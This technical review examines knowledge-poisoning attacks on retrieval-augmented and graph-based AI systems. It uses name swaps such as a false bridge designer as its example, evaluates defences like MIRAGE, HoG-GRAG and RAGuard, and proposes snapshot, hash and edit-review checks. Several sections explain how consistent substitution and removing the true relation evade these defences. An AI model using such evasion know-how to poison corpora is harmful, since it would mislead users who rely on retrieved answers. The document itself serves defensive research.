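The largest gain, 19.4 points, came on TriviaQA with 100 articles altered. Searching with one randomly chosen new question scored 28.9% there, so most of the gain came from finding other pages. The counting rule mattered more when the attacker had altered only one article. In that case, a plain vote among the new answers scored 49.4% on Natural Questions, no better than no defence, so the whole improvement to 63.9% came from the counting rule.

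The defence needs subjects that many pages cover, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that it will work less well for others. Only one page names the designer of the Orlen Bridge, so every rewording of the question retrieves that page. The rule also counts passages rather than pages, so a long article that repeats a false name could supply more than five passages by itself. An operator who adopts the rule should count separate pages instead.

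### Mapping which claims agree

The MIRAGE defence, from Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), shares only its name with the MIRAGE attack. It treats each sentence in 20 retrieved passages as a claim and looks for claims in different passages that support or contradict each other. To save time, it compares two sentences only if they share enough words:

overlap = words in common / distinct words in the shorter sentence ≥ 0.62.

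A name swap leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so the altered sentence will usually pass this test against the original but may fail against a paraphrase of it. "The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr" and "Marta Velin was the engineer behind the Orlen Bridge" each have eight distinct words and share four. Their overlap is 0.5, so MIRAGE never compares them.

For each pair that passes, a natural language inference model estimates whether the sentences agree. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the most relevant claims, adding words such as "myth" and "correction" to the search. Each claim then gets a score:

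s = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r,

where n is the number of claims that support it, t is a trust rating for its web domain (from 0.2 for a forum to 0.9 for Wikipedia), and r is its search relevance from 0 to 1. The first supporting claim adds 0.69. A false claim with one supporter therefore always outscores a true claim with none, whatever their sources.

MIRAGE uses these scores and the contradictions to discard claims that fit badly with the rest. If more than 98% of the remaining links are contradictions, or all the remaining claims come from one web domain, the model then ignores the documents and answers from its parametric knowledge.

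Eletter and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured factuality with a score from 0 to 100 that rewards an answer for containing many claims that a web search supports. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages were:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

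Much of this recovery comes from the model's memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 with no documents. MIRAGE rejected the documents for about half the questions when half the passages were altered, and for all the questions when every passage was altered. On a private fact such as the Orlen Bridge's designer, the model would have no memorized answer to use instead.

The results don't show how well MIRAGE handles name swaps, because the paper doesn't report them separately for each kind of alteration. About a quarter of the altered passages changed a single fact, for example by moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. The rest reversed statements, framed facts misleadingly or added invented details.

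MIRAGE may also have rejected all the fully altered passages because they had no web addresses. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to include addresses when it wrote them, and MIRAGE labels a passage without an address as coming from the domain "unknown". If the passages lost their original addresses, 20 of them would have counted as one source, which would have been enough for MIRAGE to reject them. The paper doesn't make clear whether the addresses were lost. Consistent with this explanation, switching off the test for different domains lowered the score on fully altered passages by 26.5%, compared with 4.9% for switching off the test for contradictions. A page with a swapped name keeps its address, so anyone adopting MIRAGE should first check in the published code whether the altered passages kept theirs.

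### Checking a question one step at a time

HoG-GRAG, presented in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026), applies a similar idea to graphs. It splits a question into steps, such as "Who designed the Orlen Bridge?" and "Where was that person born?" A language model answers each step from the part of the graph the system has retrieved. The defence raises an alarm if a step has no answer or more than one.

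It then tries to repair the evidence by searching the full graph for missing relations and trying rival answers one at a time, going back a step if one fails. The answering model receives only the relations that form a complete chain.

The tests used planted text modelled on the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, which adds a rival relation and leaves the true one in the graph. They covered Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, with 300 attacked two-step questions from each of two question sets. The alarm went off for 71% to 83% of attacked questions and 6% to 9% of clean ones. Repair recovered the correct answer in 61% to 85% of cases.

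These figures are of little use for judging name swaps, because the repair assumes that the attacker has not removed any true relations. A swap on the Orlen Bridge page removes the relation to Velin. Each step then has only one answer, Korr for the first and Pelm for the second, so the method raises no alarm and repairs nothing.

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe a real miss of this kind. The question was which stadium the football coach Jeff Tisdel won a bowl game in with Nevada. The planted text led the system to the Rose Bowl instead of the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl. The Rose Bowl is also a bowl game, so the next step found a stadium for it and the chain looked complete. The alarm would be more likely to catch a careless swap, such as one naming a designer with no birthplace in the graph.

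### When every document gives the same false name

Suppose n pages name the designer of the Orlen Bridge and an attacker changes m of them to Ines Korr. The number of pairs of pages that disagree is

m(n − m).

If the attacker instead puts a different false name on each altered page, those pages also disagree with one another, and the number of pairs is

m(n − m) + m(m − 1)/2.

With ten pages, the counts are:

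| Pages altered | Disagreeing pairs, same false name | Disagreeing pairs, different false names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |

Name substitution creates contradictions between documents only when some of them keep the original name. Even then, a contradiction doesn't reveal which name is true. Among ten pages compared in pairs, altering two produces as many disagreements as altering eight, and with eight altered, a majority vote would choose the substituted name, Korr.

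MIRAGE's tests probably resembled the last column, because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately. Eletter and colleagues expect correct claims to repeat across sources and false ones to conflict, but acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods could look trustworthy. Under consistent substitution, the false claim would have all the support.

A fourth defence, *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), looks for documents with an unusual influence on the answer. It is unrelated to the fluency filter of the same name. *RAGuard* retrieves five documents and generates the answer six times, once with all five and then leaving out each document in turn. It discards the document whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model most certain. In tests on Natural Questions where 5% to 30% of the examples were poisoned, it reduced the attack success rate to zero.

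If several pages name Korr, though, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. If only one page names a designer, removing it changes the answer whether the name is true or false, so the defence would be just as likely to discard an accurate page as a poisoned one.

None of these four defences was tested on consistent substitution. Weller and colleagues came closest when they altered every article in the first set of search results, but the true answer remained on other pages, where their defence found it. They ruled out altering the whole corpus because changing millions of Wikipedia pages is beyond most attackers. That is reasonable for Wikipedia, but a dataset supplier or company wiki administrator could alter a whole corpus. A complete renaming like LogicPoison's also keeps the graph's structure, so even a perfect map of the relations would not reveal it.

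Contradictions are also common in collections that nobody has attacked. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reports on a study that used a language model and a search tool to find conflicting claims, and estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia are inconsistent with others. At that rate, a collection of one million claims would have 33,000 inconsistent ones without any attack. If an attacker altered another 1,000 and a checker found every conflict, only about 3% of its alarms would be due to the attack.

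Several pages may agree because their writers copied the same mistake. In 2008, a student edited Wikipedia to say that the coati, a South American mammal, is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a nickname the student had invented. The claim stayed there for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books. Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source for the name. A defence that counts agreeing documents would have rated the nickname as more reliable as it spread.

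### Looking for the change instead of the error

An edited document differs from its earlier version, and a program can find that difference without knowing which version is true. Comparing documents with each other does not reveal consistent substitution, but every edited page still differs from its earlier version.

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that changes if a file's contents change. The operator records the hash of each approved page and calculates it again before indexing. If the two hashes differ, the page has changed since it was approved, but the hash doesn't show what changed.

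To find out what changed, the operator needs the old text too. A trusted snapshot is a complete copy from a known date that nobody can overwrite. It should be stored where people who can edit the live pages can't alter it, since an insider who can change both can make them match. An edit history, like a wiki's, also records who made each change and when.

With both versions, a program can pick out the edits most likely to be name swaps:

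> Before: The Orlen Bridge was designed by Marta Velin.
> After: The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr.

The program lines up the two sentences, marks the words that differ, and runs a named-entity recogniser on them. Here the only change is that one person's name has replaced another's, so the program queues the edit for human review. It handles changed dates and numbers the same way.

Honest corrections and updates will enter the queue as well. Some details can help the reviewer decide which to examine first:

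- The fact should not change, as with the designer of a finished bridge.
- The citation is the same as before. A real correction often comes with a new source, while a swapped name may now contradict the source beside it.
- The same replacement appears on many pages. If "Velin" became "Korr" on 40 pages in one week, either someone corrected a widespread error or someone is carrying out a consistent substitution.
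- The same person made other suspicious edits.

Replacing a name more thoroughly helps an attacker avoid contradictions, but it also makes the substitution easier to detect, because the same pair of names appears more often in the list of changes.

An attacker can try to avoid the queue by rewording the sentence along with the name. The queue should therefore include any edit that removes a name, date or number from a statement, with edits that only replace one of these items at the top. There seems to be no published test of such a queue on name swaps, so an operator would have to measure its detection rate.

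The review workload may be manageable. Suppose a collection has 100,000 pages, 2% of them change each day, and 5% of those changes affect only names, dates or numbers. That leaves 100 edits to review each day, which would take one person about eight hours at five minutes each. Reviewing only important pages would take less time.

### Snapshots and hashes for web-scale data

Carlini and colleagues recommended that very large datasets distributed as lists of web addresses include a hash of each item, so that anyone who downloads the items later can discard those that have changed. Six of the ten datasets they studied now include hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most widely used download tool.

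Hash checks can also reject a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared copies of an image dataset from 2018 and 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them probably harmless.

Web pages probably have the same problem, because a new advertisement or menu changes the file. An operator can reduce false alarms by extracting the main text and hashing only that. For text, the operator can also respond to a mismatch by comparing the two versions instead of automatically removing the document.

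Wikipedia snapshots need a different defence, because a snapshot can include a bad edit that editors reverse soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed false edits could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and note that blocks and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

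They proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, so that nobody knows when a particular page will be copied. They also proposed holding each snapshot for a while and applying any reversals by trusted editors before release. They estimated that editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding the snapshot for a day would cut the share of bad edits that remain from about 50% to 10%.

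These percentages only include edits that somebody eventually reversed, because Carlini and colleagues identified bad edits from later edits whose comments marked them as reversals. A plausible false name that nobody noticed would not be in their data, so a one-day delay probably removes a much smaller share of name swaps.

Someone who already has several snapshots can look for names that change and then change back. If the June and August snapshots credit Velin and the July one credits Korr, the July copy probably contains an edit that someone later reversed. This test takes little effort and doesn't require knowing who designed the bridge, but it can't find a swap that is still on the page.

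Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, is harder to protect. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted snapshot to compare with and no curator who can identify malicious edits. A legitimate page can also change completely from one crawl to the next. They suggest trusting information only if it appears on many websites, but those sites may have copied the same error.

### How long false facts last on Wikipedia

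Wikipedia keeps a public history of every page, and many volunteers watch for bad edits. This makes it a favourable place to test whether people notice false facts when the earlier version is available, but the results of such tests vary widely.

In 2004, the researcher Alexander Halavais added false facts to several Wikipedia articles. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) cites his claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years and that *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected some of the errors to last, but editors watching the list of recent changes removed them all within three hours, according to a news report quoted by Jerz.

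Editors may have found some of these edits by checking who made them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) explains that an editor who catches one bad edit can look up the same user's other changes. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this in a 2008 experiment with false statements about philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of the statements within 48 hours. The median response time was two and a quarter hours, and about twice that on less prominent pages.

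*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports a repeat of the 2008 experiment with the same statements (method summarised in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, Bayer, 2023). Magnus made 33 changes between July and November 2022, one at a time and from different internet addresses. Each added a false biographical or factual claim of one or two sentences to the page of a well-known dead philosopher. Editors corrected 12 of the 33 (36%) within 48 hours, the same share as in 2008 after adjustment.

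With only 33 changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 53%. Magnus removed every remaining falsehood after 48 hours, so the experiment can't show how long they would have lasted. It does suggest that Carlini and colleagues' figure of 90% within a day mostly describes more obvious vandalism.

In the 2008 experiment, Magnus added false sentences, and editors marked some of them as needing a citation even when they didn't remove them. A swapped name may be harder to notice. It often sits in a sentence that already has a citation, so editors have less reason to ask for one. But anyone who opens the cited source can see that it gives a different name.

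Errors that take outside knowledge to detect can last for years. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that editors took a median of nearly four years to correct citations to retracted research. In the physical sciences, the median was 228 days. The citations were not malicious and were often correct when added, so comparing the page with its earlier versions would not have revealed the problem.

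Reviewing edits before they appear works better than waiting for someone to notice the bad ones, at least for poor edits in general. Some Wikipedias use Flagged Revisions, a feature that can hide a new or unregistered user's edits from readers until a trusted editor approves them. A 2022 study of 17 language editions, which Bayer also summarises, found that the feature was very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of public view, with little evidence that it discouraged people from contributing.

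The main drawback is delay. On Russian Wikipedia, the median wait for review of an unregistered user's edit was more than 13 days in 2023. A queue limited to changed names, dates and numbers should be shorter. But the study measured low-quality edits of every kind, many easy to recognise. A reviewer who checks only whether an edit looks reasonable would probably approve the change to Ines Korr.

All these figures combine the work of volunteers and automatic tools, so they can't show how well a tool would catch a swapped name without help from people.

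### When there is no clean earlier version

Comparing versions fails if an attacker, such as a dataset's supplier, altered the page before the operator first saved it. Later checks will then show no change because the saved copy they use for comparison is already false.

A second copy obtained by another route can solve this. The operator can download a sample of pages directly from the original publisher, or find an archived copy from before the supplier handled the data, and compare the names, dates and numbers with those in the supplier's version. If the supplier altered 1% of pages, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered page about 95% of the time. If the supplier altered only the Orlen Bridge page in a collection of 100,000, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss it, so the operator should also compare every page that supports an important answer.

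Some sources, such as uploaded reports and pages on small websites, have no version history. The operator can start one by saving the text and source of each document on arrival and keeping old versions after every update. This makes any later swap visible, though it can't show whether the first copy was accurate.
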